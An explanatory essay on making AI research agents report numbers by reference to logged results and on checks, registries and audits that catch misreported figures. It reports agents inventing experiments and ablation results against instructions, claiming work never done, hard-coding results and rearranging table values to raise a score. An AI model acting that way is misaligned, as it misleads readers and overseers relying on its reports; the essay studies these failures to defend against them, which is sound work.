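Tables suit automation even better, since one table can hold dozens of values and its layout is predictable. A script can write the complete table to a file, which the manuscript can include with one line, such as `\input{stability_table}`. The sentence can then leave out the numbers, as in "G88S is the more destabilising of the two changes (Table 1)." If the reader needs the difference of 0.68, the script can add a row for it.

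Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe a recent example in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. Their agent starts from a published machine-learning paper, tries to improve on its method and writes a new paper with Claude Code. In an early version, the writing agent received summaries of the experiments as JSON files, a common format for structured data. The team then added a program that converts the summaries of ablation studies into finished LaTeX tables. (An ablation study removes or changes one part of a method to see how much it contributes.)

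They report that this "significantly reduced numerical transcription errors", but they don't give an error rate before or after. The claim is plausible, because a program that copies fields into a table is unlikely to swap two digits. It would still be useful to know how many errors remained in the surrounding prose. The team generated tables this way only for the ablation studies, and the agent still wrote all the sections and captions. Two of the three papers the team examined described additional experiments that never took place.

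The notations differ mainly in what the model writes and in what happens if the predictor later returns 1.20 for G88S:

| Notation | 2.05 in the draft | 0.68 in the draft | After the result changes to 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymGen | field name | expression using two fields | both values update |
| data-to-paper | typed digits inside a link | formula using typed, linked digits | both stay the same until the model rewrites them |
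| LaTeX macros | macro name | another macro, which the script calculates | both values update |
| Generated table | not in the sentence | not in the sentence | the table updates |

None of them changes the word "more", or the claim that G88S is the more destabilising variant.

### Should the model see the values?

A model can write `{{ g88s.ddg }}` without being given the value, 2.05. Developers must therefore decide whether to give the model the values or only their names. SymGen and data-to-paper both give it the values.

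Hiding the numbers from the model has some advantages. The model can't miscopy them or adjust its description of the method to suit the outcome, and if it types a result anyway, a reviewer knows that the number didn't come from the log.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) includes a prompt for making a model write sentences such as "The star was a distance of {value} from the Earth". The model must not write real numbers, and software later replaces the placeholder with random digits. Almost any value will do because the aim is to produce varied examples of text containing long numbers.

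A scientific sentence usually depends on the value. Suppose the model receives only this:

```
a42v.ddg    number, kcal/mol
g88s.ddg    number, kcal/mol
```

It can report both results, but it can't know which variant to call less stable. If it writes "more than A42V", it is guessing. One solution is to let software choose the word as well:

```
{% set gap = (g88s.ddg - a42v.ddg) | round(2) %}
G88S is destabilised by {{ g88s.ddg }} kcal/mol,
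{{ gap | abs }} {{ "more" if gap > 0 else "less" }} than A42V.
```

With the original values, this prints "0.68 more than A42V". If G88S falls to 1.20, it prints "0.17 less than A42V" instead of the nonsensical "-0.17 more". But whoever writes the template has to think of every case. Two equal values would give "0.0 less than A42V", and a negative value for G88S would mean the change makes the protein more stable, so "destabilised" would be wrong too.

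Software can easily choose between "more" and "less". It's much harder to write a rule for whether a difference of 0.68 is large enough to matter, given the predictor's usual error, or whether the result is surprising and needs another experiment. If a fault in the code produced 205 instead of 2.05, a model given only the value's name would put it in the report, though it might have noticed that the effect was implausible if it had seen the number.

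Hiding values may not stop a model from inventing them either. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested language models that had received extra training on financial text. When the input contained no absolute figures, two of these models made up amounts of money at rates of 96.7% and 90.0%, compared with 0% for the original model. The second model still had rates of 85% to 95% when figures were supplied. The results therefore depended heavily on the model's training, and a system that hides values would still need to check for typed numbers.

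When an automated reviewer asked for more ablation studies, Miyai and colleagues' research agent often invented some. It kept doing so despite an explicit instruction not to invent data, and stopped only when the team also gave it detailed, well-organised results. This suggests that a writer with too little information is more likely to fill the gaps itself, although the team didn't test hidden values directly.

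Even when the values are available, writing in references can make it harder to reason about them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked models 32 questions about company finances, many of which required a comparison, such as which of two firms had the higher market value. The models received all the figures in every version of the test. The table shows how many answers one of the authors judged acceptable when the prompt contained no examples:

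| Model | Typed values | References, direct | References, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 of 32 | 21 of 32 | not used |
| GPT-4 | 30 of 32 | 28 of 32 | 29 of 32 |

GPT-3.5 would write references to all the figures it needed to compare, then pick the wrong one as the largest. The authors think the references made it harder to check which value was highest. A model can refer back to numbers it has just written, but `{{ data.NFLX.BookValue }}` doesn't help it decide whether Netflix's book value is bigger than another company's. Other answers failed because of faulty references, so the comparison problem explains only part of the gap. GPT-4 lost two answers, and with three examples in the prompt it lost none.

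A research agent needs its early results to decide what to do next, so hiding the values throughout a project would be impractical. Developers could instead hide them just at the writing stage, by starting a new conversation that contains the names of the results but not the earlier tool output. Since data-to-paper already uses separate conversations, it could do this without much redesign, but somebody would then have to supply the comparisons and judgements in another form.

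SymGen's indirect method is a reasonable compromise for the protein report. The model first writes that G88S is destabilised by 2.05 kcal/mol, 0.68 more than A42V. It then replaces the digits with references and an expression for the difference. The model has both values when it chooses the word "more", and the printed numbers still come from the stored results.

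## What stops the agent from typing a number anyway?

The notation doesn't stop a model from writing 2.05 instead of `{{ call_13.ddg }}`. Even with SymGen's prompts, GPT-4 typed some of its numbers directly. Readers can rely on a report that uses these references only if developers enforce the rule against typed numbers, and what happens to a typed number depends on where they enforce it.

They have four places to do so. Suppose the model types 2.50 for G88S, although the run log contains 2.05:

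| Where the rule sits | What happens to the typed 2.50 |
|---|---|
| In the prompt | It goes into the report |
| In a check on the draft | A program finds no stored 2.50, and removes the number or rejects the draft |
| In the renderer | The reader sees the number without a mark of verification |
| In who may write to the log | It goes into the report, but the agent can't add a 2.50 to the log to back it up |

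Most systems combine several of these methods. Restricting access to the log doesn't remove a typed number from the draft, but checking the draft is of little use without that restriction, because the check compares the draft with whatever the log contains.

### Instructions only make typed numbers rarer

Google's PaperOrchestra relies solely on prompt instructions telling the model not to hallucinate numbers. Stricter systems also use instructions. Solatorio's sample prompt, for example, makes it "mandatory" for the model to put every number it gets from a tool inside a tag.

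Instructions not to type numbers are worth having, but a model that obeys them 99.5% of the time will still type about two of the numbers in a 400-number report, and nobody will know which two. A better model will break the rule less often, but readers still won't be able to tell which numbers break it. A program has to check the draft to find them.

### A registry that the writer can't change

AutoResearchClaw, the system from Liu and colleagues that checks typed numbers against a number registry, takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. Most of its test topics are in machine learning, where an experiment usually compares several conditions, such as different methods. Researchers repeat each condition with different random seeds, which set the computer's random choices, because a single run may be lucky. For every condition, the registry holds the result from each seed,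 plus the mean and standard deviation.

Before the model drafts the paper, software turns the registry into finished LaTeX tables and puts them in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to build its own results tables. The model could still change a digit when copying a table into the draft, which is why the program that checks the draft afterwards must check these tables too.

That program compares each number only with the values stored for the relevant condition. Suppose the agent writes that A42V is destabilised by 2.05 kcal/mol. A search of the whole registry would find 2.05 and accept the sentence, but a search of the A42V results would find only 1.37 and reject it. The narrower search is therefore better, although it can still miss a mix-up between two metrics of the same condition. Liu and colleagues don't explain how the program matches a sentence to its condition, which is easy for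 a table row but much harder for a phrase like "the second variant".

A number that doesn't match the registry leads to rejection only in the abstract, experiments and results sections. Elsewhere, a visible placeholder replaces it. This softer rule makes sense for an introduction, which may quote figures from other papers. But those figures won't be in the registry, so a placeholder could presumably replace a correct one.

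AutoResearchClaw also stops before drafting a paper if the experiments have produced no usable measurement. Liu and colleagues ran ten topics at each of seven levels of human involvement. Thirteen of the 70 runs produced no valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at this point. The causes ranged from missing software packages and datasets that wouldn't load to experiments too ambitious for the time available. Stopping is right in each case, but for the person running the system, the run ends the same way whether the fix is a two-minute installation or a new experimental design. Liu and colleagues want later versions to produce a draft that states what went wrong.

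### What changed when the developers removed verification

Liu and colleagues also ran an ablation study, removing one mechanism at a time. They used ten topics with no human input, ran each configuration three times per topic, and kept the best-scoring paper. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| | With verification | Without verification |
|---|---|---|
| Topics with a completed paper | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
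| Average quality score | 5.62 | 5.48 |
| Accepted papers | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Did a manual audit find fabricated values? | No | Yes |

With verification switched off, three of the five accepted papers contained values that appear in no measurement record. Judged by acceptance rate alone, the system would appear to work better without verification. The scoring rewarded papers for numbers that the experiments never produced, which is a good reason not to substitute a quality score for checking.

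The test covered only ten topics, and the people who built the system did the audit. Keeping the best of three papers may also have exaggerated the difference, because if invented results raise a paper's score, picking the highest score favours papers that contain them. The comparison removed verification as a whole, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the ready-made tables and how much from the check on the draft.

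One of the papers that passed the check was useless because its experiment had gone wrong. It was supposed to compare eight versions of cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will perform on new data, but the experiment gave exactly zero bias for all eight. The check accepted those zeros because they were real measurements and so were in the registry. A separate program detected that the conditions were identical, but it could only issue a warning, and the run continued.

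### How close does a number have to be?

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, which runs on AutoResearchClaw's software. SAGE is mainly meant to diagnose failed experiments, but it also has its own two-part control on reported numbers.

Before drafting, SAGE uses the best experiment's summary to list the permitted values, which are the metrics, the numbers for each condition and the differences between pairs of conditions. For the protein report, the list could include 1.37, 2.05 and their difference, 0.68. SAGE puts this list in the prompt, with an instruction to leave out "±" figures where nobody measured the variation. Ma and colleagues don't expect the model always to comply, so after drafting, a second program checks every number in the tables against a registry and replaces any unmatched value with three dashes. It also rejects drafts that contain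 no measured metrics or that name conditions the experiments didn't include.

The table check allows a relative tolerance of 1%, meaning that a typed number can differ from the stored one by up to 1% of its size. For the G88S result, the calculation is:

```
1% of 2.05        =  0.0205
lowest accepted   =  2.05 - 0.0205  =  2.0295
highest accepted  =  2.05 + 0.0205  =  2.0705
```

With two decimal places, the check would still reject 2.50 but would accept 2.03, 2.04, 2.05, 2.06 and 2.07, even though the predictor returned only one of these.

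Ma and colleagues chose the tolerance to allow for rounding, but rounding to two decimals changes a number by at most 0.005, about a quarter of what the check allows here. The registry also stores rounded versions of each value, so it isn't clear why the tolerance is so large. The allowed range also grows with the number. For a difference of 0.68, the range is 0.6732 to 0.6868, so only 0.68 itself passes at two decimals. For a test accuracy of 90%, anything from 89.1% to 90.9% passes, and the entire improvement a machine-learning paper claims can be smaller than that.

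SAGE's control covers tables but not prose, so the two can contradict each other. One SAGE paper compared computer models of metabolism in the bacterium *E. coli*. The experiment ran properly and measured a growth rate of 0.4678 per hour. The language model put this figure in the abstract and body of the paper, but the checking program replaced it with dashes in the table. The program also left a runtime ratio printed as "4,---×", and one set of dashes appeared in bold as the best result in its column. An automated judge gave this paper 5 out of 10 and gave 6 to a rival paper that had no measurements and disclosed this.

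Some other deletions came from a bug in how the program read commas in large numbers. It turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000" and corrupted 24 correct values in one paper before Ma and colleagues fixed it. In a separate strict review, Claude Opus 4.8 found blank or damaged results tables in all eight SAGE papers.

These faults can be fixed. For the *E. coli* paper, Ma and colleagues suggest filling the table cells directly from the registry, which would amount to report by reference for tables. The table check deleted correct numbers, and we don't know how many invented ones it caught, because their ablation removes parts of the failure diagnosis but never the check itself.

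### Marking numbers in the renderer

Solatorio's protocol, Proof-Carrying Numbers, puts the check in the renderer. The model can type any number, but it can't mark that number as verified.

The protocol calls each stored value a claim. A claim is a structured record that gives the quantity, the country or other entity it describes, the date, the value and the unit, along with details such as the dataset's version. The model types a number inside a tag that names the claim, which Solatorio calls a claim-bound token:

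```
G88S is destabilised by <claim id="g88s_ddg">2.05</claim> kcal/mol,
0.68 more than A42V.
```

Here the 2.05 matches its claim and gets a mark that shows its source. The 0.68 has no tag, so it appears as plain text. Solatorio leaves verifying derived values to future work, so a correct 0.68 and an invented one look the same to the reader.

A policy, which the developer or the data provider chooses, determines what counts as a match. Solatorio's demonstration uses the World Bank's figure for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, stored as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, the policy demanded exact equality, and the renderer attached a warning to a perfectly reasonable number. Other policies would have treated it differently:

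| Policy | What it accepts for this figure |
|---|---|
| Exact equality | 5.69201612823412 only |
| Rounding to two decimals | 5.69 |
| Rounding to a whole number | 6, but also 6.4, because the rule rounds both numbers before comparing them |
| Tolerance of 1%, with a qualifier | "about 5.7", but not 5.7 alone |

Another policy accounts for scale, so "2.05K" can match 2,050. Solatorio suggests requiring exact equality for drug doses and agreement to one decimal place for economic growth.

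The tolerance policy seems better than SAGE's because it requires the agent to say in the sentence that the number is approximate. Under the whole-number policy, the renderer would mark the 6 as verified when a model gives the Philippines' growth as 6%, which is one of Solatorio's own examples of an error. Readers therefore need to know which policy produced a mark.

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. Each depends on an assumption about the model, the renderer or the data:

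| Property | What it guarantees | What it assumes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Every number marked as verified matches a stored claim under the policy | The claim itself may be wrong |
| Completeness | Every number with a valid tag and a matching value gets the mark | The model attaches the tag |
| Fail-closed behaviour | A number with no tag, an unknown claim or a failed match never gets the mark | Readers understand that an unmarked number is unverified |
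| Monotonicity | Making the policy stricter never adds marks | One policy is strictly tighter than the other |
| Resistance to spoofing | The model can't get the mark by writing a tick or the word "verified" | The renderer computes the status and ignores such text |
| Tamper evidence (optional) | A claim that someone has altered fails the check | The digital signatures and hashes are secure |

The proofs take only a few lines each because the properties follow almost directly from how the verifier works, and a guarantee this simple is easy to trust. The code repository for Solatorio's protocol describes it as "formally verified", but the paper only sketches proofs about the protocol. They don't show that the published TypeScript and Python code is free of bugs.

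Soundness also covers only whether a value matches its claim. If the model wrote that A42V is destabilised by 2.05 but attached the G88S tag, the number would match its claim and get the mark, even though the sentence would be false.

The larger practical uncertainty is how often models attach the tags. If a model tags only half its numbers, the reader has to check the other half by hand. Solatorio reports that early experiments gave "reasonable recall" with prompting or light additional training, but gives no figure. The protocol's intended setting is also easier than a research agent's. The World Bank's project page describes it mainly as a way to show official statistics, financial figures and published research data in AI-written answers, where a trusted source already holds each value. A research agent would first have to produce the values, then derive many of the numbers in its report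 from them.

### Which numbers do the checks leave out?

A stricter renderer that rejected any draft with a digit outside a reference would reject the protein sentence, because the names A42V and G88S contain digits. Scientific reports also often contain digits in dates, software versions, section numbers and dataset names like CIFAR-10. The developer therefore has to allow exceptions, and within each one the model can still type digits freely.

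Checks that search for numbers have a related difficulty. AutoResearchClaw's program extracts "every numeric claim", but Liu and colleagues don't define what counts as one. Any such program has to deal with several kinds of content that don't look like a decimal in a results table:

- Small integers are hard to verify by matching. A registry of any size probably contains a 3 somewhere, so finding one says little about whether "3 of the 5 runs" is right. If the developer exempts small integers to avoid false alarms, nobody checks them.
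- Number words such as "half", "twice" and "none" can make a quantitative claim without any digits.
- A figure is usually an image, and a program that reads the draft's text sees only the file name. Code may have drawn the chart correctly, but the model types the caption.
- Experimental settings, such as the number of training rounds, come from a configuration file. A registry of results won't contain them unless someone adds them.

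A sentence about the protein variants could use three of these: "G88S is half again as harmful as A42V in all 3 runs (Figure 2)." A program that looks only for decimals would find nothing to check, even though the claim is strong. With references, the renderer could compute the ratio and the count, but software would still have to choose or verify the words around them.

A developer can easily ban number words in the results section, store the settings alongside the results, and generate captions from the same data as the charts. It's harder to know when to stop adding rules, because each new one also catches harmless sentences. A team that publishes a check should state which numbers the check covers, so that readers don't assume "all numbers verified" includes numbers the program never examined.

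### Who may write to the log?

Every check so far compares the report with stored values, so it can't catch a value that was stored wrongly. In the strictest arrangement, the software that runs each tool records the results. When the stability predictor returns 2.05, that software saves the value before the agent sees it, and the agent can read the entry but not change it. If the agent copies tool results into its own log instead, it can miscopy them there as easily as in the report.

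The log should also be append-only, so that if the agent runs the predictor three times and reports only the most striking answer, a reader can see the other two.

Hashes make later changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file or record, and it changes if anyone alters the content. In a hash chain, each entry also includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. With invented and much shortened hashes, the two predictor results might look like this:

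```
entry 12   A42V   1.37 kcal/mol   previous: 9c1e   hash: 4b70
entry 13   G88S   2.05 kcal/mol   previous: 4b70   hash: e2d5
```

If someone later changes the 1.37 in entry 12, that entry's hash will no longer match the 4b70 recorded in entry 13. This only helps if someone other than the agent holds a copy of the latest hash or the key that signs the entries. Otherwise, anyone who can rewrite the log can recompute the whole chain. The hash also doesn't show whether 1.37 was correct when it was logged.

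Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for logs of this kind in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. They argue that recording every call to a model or tool isn't enough, because a reviewer who doubts a sentence would have to search thousands of calls to find its source. Their format therefore gives each scientific claim its own record. Another record links the claim to its evidence, giving the value, its location and its role in the argument.

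In one example, a draft claims a result of 87.4, but the linked metrics file contains 84.7. A checking program compares the two and records the failure, along with both values and the program's version. If the agent corrects the draft, the old claim and the failed check remain in the log. Every final claim must have linked evidence, a failed check or a label saying that nothing supports it. When a laboratory has to hide private data, the log still shows that the entry exists, so reviewers can tell hidden evidence from missing evidence.

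Yin and colleagues' format identifies which agent, tool or person added each entry, but it doesn't require the tool to record its own results. An agent could write down the predictor's answer itself and still comply, although a careful reader would see who wrote the entry. The format requires hashes or references for the stored files, and they recommend signatures and hash chains for high-stakes uses. They specify the format but report no test of it. They suggest some good tests, such as measuring whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with these logs than with the best existing records.

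AutoResearchClaw goes further by running its experiments in a sealed container, where the code can report a measurement only through functions that it can't modify. The system turns off network access during experiments, partly so that the code can't download precomputed results. Before an experiment runs, another program checks its code for metric values written in as constants (a static check).

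These controls make it hard for the writing model to add a number to the registry. But the model also writes the experiment's code, which calculates the values that the protected functions record. The static check catches one obvious way for those values to be false, but a faulty calculation can still pass the check, and its result then enters the registry as a genuine measurement.

Some evidence suggests that better records make agents' reports easier to audit. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, which keeps failed checks and repairs in its run records and has separate validators inspect each stage's output. The paper also reports an audit of claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems. On a task about memory for language-model agents, the auditors couldn't verify 4 of XCIENTIST's 69 claims about experimental results,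 compared with 9 of 19 for a system called EvoScientist. They confirmed no mismatch between claim and evidence for either system. This doesn't show that XCIENTIST's claims were more often true, only that auditors could reach a verdict on a larger share of them.

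## Which reporting errors do these designs remove?

Report by reference changes how a stored result gets into the text, so its value depends on how many of an agent's errors happen at that step. Several studies of ordinary agent-written papers found that agents often misreport their work, but it's harder to tell from these studies how many of the errors are copying errors.

### What goes wrong in ordinary agent papers

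In the benchmark from Lee and colleagues, 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check even though the agents worked under favourable conditions. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each agent received the original paper, its code and its data, and had to return a new paper with the code and logs behind it. The agents had no time limit, and the task description required every number in the paper to trace to an entry in the logs.

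GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that also took part as one of the nine agents, graded every submission four times. A paper passed only if it met every integrity criterion for its topic. Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping categories, including these:

- 90 papers didn't match their code.
- 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.
- 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed.
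- 15 misreported the results of a baseline, the existing method used for comparison.
- 2 presented hard-coded results as computed ones, meaning that the agent had written the values into its code.

One wrong number can put a paper among the 85, so the count doesn't show what share of the numbers were wrong.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-analysed the same judgments one criterion at a time. Of 2,376 verdicts on integrity criteria, 469 were failures, and the rates varied widely:

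| What the criterion checks | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| The agent ran what the paper claims it ran | 26% |
| The paper reports baselines honestly | 8% |
| The paper doesn't report results selectively | 5% |
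| The code contains no hard-coded values | 1% |

Number traceability is the criterion closest to what a reference fixes, but references wouldn't remove all of that 38%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled a sample of numbers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but belonged to a different result.

References could, however, fix some mismatches between paper and code. In one of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' examples, the paper reports 400 rounds of training, but the logs show 320. In another, the paper reports ten random seeds, but the agent ran nine. If the log stored these settings, a reference would print 320 and 9. References would not fix mismatches that involve no number, such as a model term that the paper describes but the final simulation never applied.

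Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, examined individual claims instead of whole papers. Their method, FabScore, uses a coding agent to list the numerical results and figure labels in a paper. The agent reads the code and logs for contradictions, runs the code if reading doesn't settle the matter, and gives each claim a verdict. Chen and colleagues applied it to 144 papers, from three automated research systems and a conference for AI-authored work, and obtained 6,978 verdicts:

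| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Verified | 50.0% |
| Unverifiable | 28.8% |
| The experiment differs from the paper's description | 16.8% |
| The reported result differs from the code's output | 3.0% |
| The input data differ from the paper's description | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to the 21.2% that Chen and colleagues call fabrication. Their definition covers any discrepancy between the described method and the code, or between a reported result and what the code produces. This includes honest programming mistakes, so the figure is not a rate of invented results. It also combines systems with very different rates, such as 0.4% for FARS, the most recent system, and 53.6% for MLR-Agent.

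FabScore's flags seem reliable. Human experts confirmed 142 of its 144 flags in a sample of 30 papers. But they didn't search for errors it had missed, so the true error rate may be higher.

The table also gives a rough idea of how many errors a reference could fix. Of the 1,479 fabricated claims, 206 had a reported result that differed from the code's output. In 85.9% of those, or about 177, the number conflicted with a stored log or results file. One FARS paper, for example, reports a change of about 10 percentage points where the results file has 2.2. Those 177 claims make up about 12% of the fabrications and 2.5% of all claims. The real number could be somewhat higher, because FabScore labels each claim only by its earliest fault. If an agent ran the wrong experiment and then miscopied its result, FabScore records only the wrong experiment.

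A much larger group, about 520 claims, came from code that used simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of an experiment. A renderer would print those values unchanged. Lee and colleagues' benchmark had a very low rate of hard-coding. This large difference may partly reflect that many of Chen and colleagues' papers came from systems built on models from 2024 and 2025, and that a single hard-coded script can supply dozens of claims.

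### How often do models miscopy numbers?

One way to measure copying errors is to give a model correct results, ask for a report, and count the wrong digits. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) did something similar. It gave coding agents a short summary of each of 51 published papers, with its original tables and figures and, where available, its code. The agents wrote each paper again from these materials, and an automated check counted major contradictions with the original. GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0 per paper, compared with 10.2 for GPT-5 and 10.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

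Those counts combine wrong numbers with fabricated results and incorrect descriptions of methods, so they don't measure copying errors alone. Many of the errors were probably guesses about details that the summary left out. On 12 of the papers, a summary about three times as long reduced Sonnet 4.6's contradictions from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper.

None of these studies measures copying errors separately, so they don't establish how often current models miscopy numbers. If a model miscopied one number in 1,000, and the errors were independent, a report with 400 numbers would have about a 33% chance of containing at least one error. At one in 10,000, the chance would be about 4%.

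### What a sound reference rules out

A sound reference points to the right entry, and a correctly written renderer fills it in. Here are four ways the model could get the protein sentence wrong by typing it:

```
copying slip       G88S is destabilised by 2.50 kcal/mol
old value          G88S is destabilised by 1.83 kcal/mol
no source          G88S is destabilised by 2.05 ± 0.12 kcal/mol
formatting slip    G88S is destabilised by 8.58 kcal/mol
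```

The copying slip can't happen with a reference, because the renderer prints what call 13 returned.

References by name protect against old values, but references by call number don't. Suppose the agent ran the predictor on an outdated protein structure at call 9 and got 1.83. After writing a draft, it noticed the problem and ran the predictor again at call 13, which gave 2.05. A typed 1.83 stays in the draft until somebody notices it. A reference such as `{{ g88s.ddg }}` prints 2.05 on the next render, provided the software has updated that name to mean the newer run, while `{{ call_9.ddg }}` will always print 1.83. Names also need a rule for which run counts, because the latest run could be a quick test with the wrong settings.

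In the third sentence, the predictor never returned an uncertainty, so the 0.12 has no source. A reference to the missing value would print "undefined" or stop the build. The model could still write `{{ 0.12 }}`, which is valid in the template language SymGen uses and prints 0.12. A strict renderer therefore also has to reject constants inside the braces. It can allow harmless ones, such as the 2 in `round(2)` or the 100 that turns a fraction into a percentage.

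The 8.58 in the last sentence is a correct conversion of 2.05 kcal/mol into kilojoules per mole, but the model left the unit as kcal/mol. A reference that inserts only the number doesn't prevent this error, because the model still types the unit. The log has to store the unit with the value, and the renderer has to convert and print them together. The renderer can also do the rounding, so that 1.37 to one decimal place always becomes 1.4. A bug in the renderer would affect every number it formats, but a developer can test the code once, whereas a model may make a new mistake in any sentence.

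The three designs handle these errors differently:

| Typed error | Executable document | Reference to a log | Typed number with a registry check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 instead of 2.05 | Impossible | Impossible | Rejected, unless 2.50 is also a stored result |
| 1.83 from the old run | Replaced at the next full build | Depends on whether the reference uses a name or a call number | Accepted if the registry keeps old runs |
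| An invented ± 0.12 | The build fails | "Undefined", or the build fails | Rejected, unless 0.12 is also a stored result |
| 8.58 with the wrong unit | Impossible if code prints value and unit together | Impossible if the renderer prints value and unit together | Rejected, but "2.05 kJ/mol" would pass a check on values alone |

The entries for executable documents and references apply only to numbers that the model writes as expressions or references. A registry check is weaker against old values because a superseded result still came from an experiment.

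### ScientistOne and its evidence tags

Google's ScientistOne is the most thorough recent attempt to tie an agent's claims to its records. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, start from the principle that every claim must trace through a recorded chain to a source. The model still types its numbers, so this is a typed-and-checked design:

1. The system saves the score of every attempted solution. In their announcement of the project, Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, describe this record as read-only.
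2. The model writes an outline and gives each factual claim an evidence tag, which names a log line, a score file, a citation or another source.
3. A program checks that each source exists and that the reported score matches the best run.
4. Another model call looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the model revises the outline. If too few claims have support, the system abandons the paper.
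5. The model writes the paper section by section, again with tags.
6. The Claim Verifier compares each claim with its source. The model then corrects or removes the claims that failed and strips out the tags.

At step 5, the protein sentence would look something like this:

```
G88S is destabilised by 2.05 kcal/mol {source: "experimental_log.md:13"}
```

Meng and colleagues report a check that allows a 5% tolerance for numbers from experiments. If the logged value were 2.05, the check would reject 2.50 but accept anything from 1.95 to 2.15 at two decimal places. The verifier also searches up to three lines above and below the tagged line, presumably because a tag may be slightly off. If line 12 held the value 1.37 for A42V, a sentence that gave 1.37 for G88S could pass if it tagged a line within three lines of line 12.

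Across 15 papers, the verifier checked 639 numerical claims and passed 627. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", and a manual inspection found at most two to four real mismatches. So nearly all the typed numbers agreed with the log to within 5%. This doesn't show how often the model would miscopy numbers without help, because the writing step receives values that the system has already checked.

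The finished paper has no tags, so a reader who wants to trace a number needs the tagged draft or the log. By contrast, data-to-paper leaves its links in the published document.

### The audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other research systems on five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions and choosing cheap routes for cloud data. Every system used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and wrote three papers per problem. The audit re-ran the code to see whether it reproduced the paper's score, looked for solutions that broke the task's rules, searched scholarly databases for every reference, and compared the method section with the code.

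| System | Score reproduced | Broke the task's rules | References that don't exist | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana AI) | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

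The score check covers only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on the speed of the hardware.

AutoResearchClaw's result is surprising because Liu and colleagues built it with a number registry, but most of its failures had little to do with copying numbers. Some of its programs crashed when re-run because helper files were missing, its copy of one scoring program differed from the official one, and another problem involved unseeded randomness. One of its papers reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had presented an internal measure as the official score, an error a registry would not catch because the system had really computed that number.

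In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures, however, the paper gave a real score from another stage of the search. A renderer would also print that score if the model pointed to it. The score check therefore tests whether submitted code reproduces a headline result, which is stricter and more useful than testing whether the model copied the digits correctly.

ScientistOne's lead can't be credited to its evidence tags alone. It retrieves its references from a scholarly database, which explains why they all exist. It also runs several searches in parallel and filters out solutions flagged for breaking the rules before it starts writing. Its developers also designed the audit and adapted the rival systems to the tasks. AI Scientist-v2 fit the tasks so poorly that they advise excluding it from comparisons of rule-breaking and method descriptions. They call the comparison a good-faith adaptation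 rather than a definitive ranking.

Human reviewers confirmed the failures on scores, rules and references, but didn't search systematically for failures the audit had missed. The audit missed at least one, in which a ScientistOne solution rearranged values between the columns of a table to raise its score. AI-Researcher's one violation was for the same trick. Only one of the five automated judges flagged the ScientistOne case, so ScientistOne's total stayed at zero.

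ScientistOne's only recorded mismatch between method and code was serious. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Meng and Pfister use almost the same phrase in their announcement as an example of the rival systems' errors.

### Has anyone compared typed and referenced numbers directly?

A fair comparison would have one model write reports on the same finished experiments, some with typed numbers and others with references, and count the wrong numbers in each group. None of the results above comes from such a test. Meng and colleagues compared whole systems. Liu and colleagues removed verification from AutoResearchClaw, but the model typed its numbers in both versions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had the same models write both ways, but they used data that had already been prepared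 and mostly scored the wording or completeness of the text.

Some data for comparing typed and inserted values already exist. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that agents in Lee and colleagues' benchmark often inserted computed values through LaTeX macros, so some of them were already reporting partly by reference. The checking program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used fills in the macros before it reads the numbers, so its scores combine typed and inserted values. Because the papers' source files are public, someone could separate the two. The comparison would only be suggestive, since an agent that writes macros may also be more careful in other ways, but it would be better evidence than we have now.

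### Will better models make references unnecessary?

If models stop making copying errors, a system that prevents them is extra work for little benefit. The results for individual agents in Lee and colleagues' benchmark give this objection some support:

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Papers with numbers that contradicted the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 |
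| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 |

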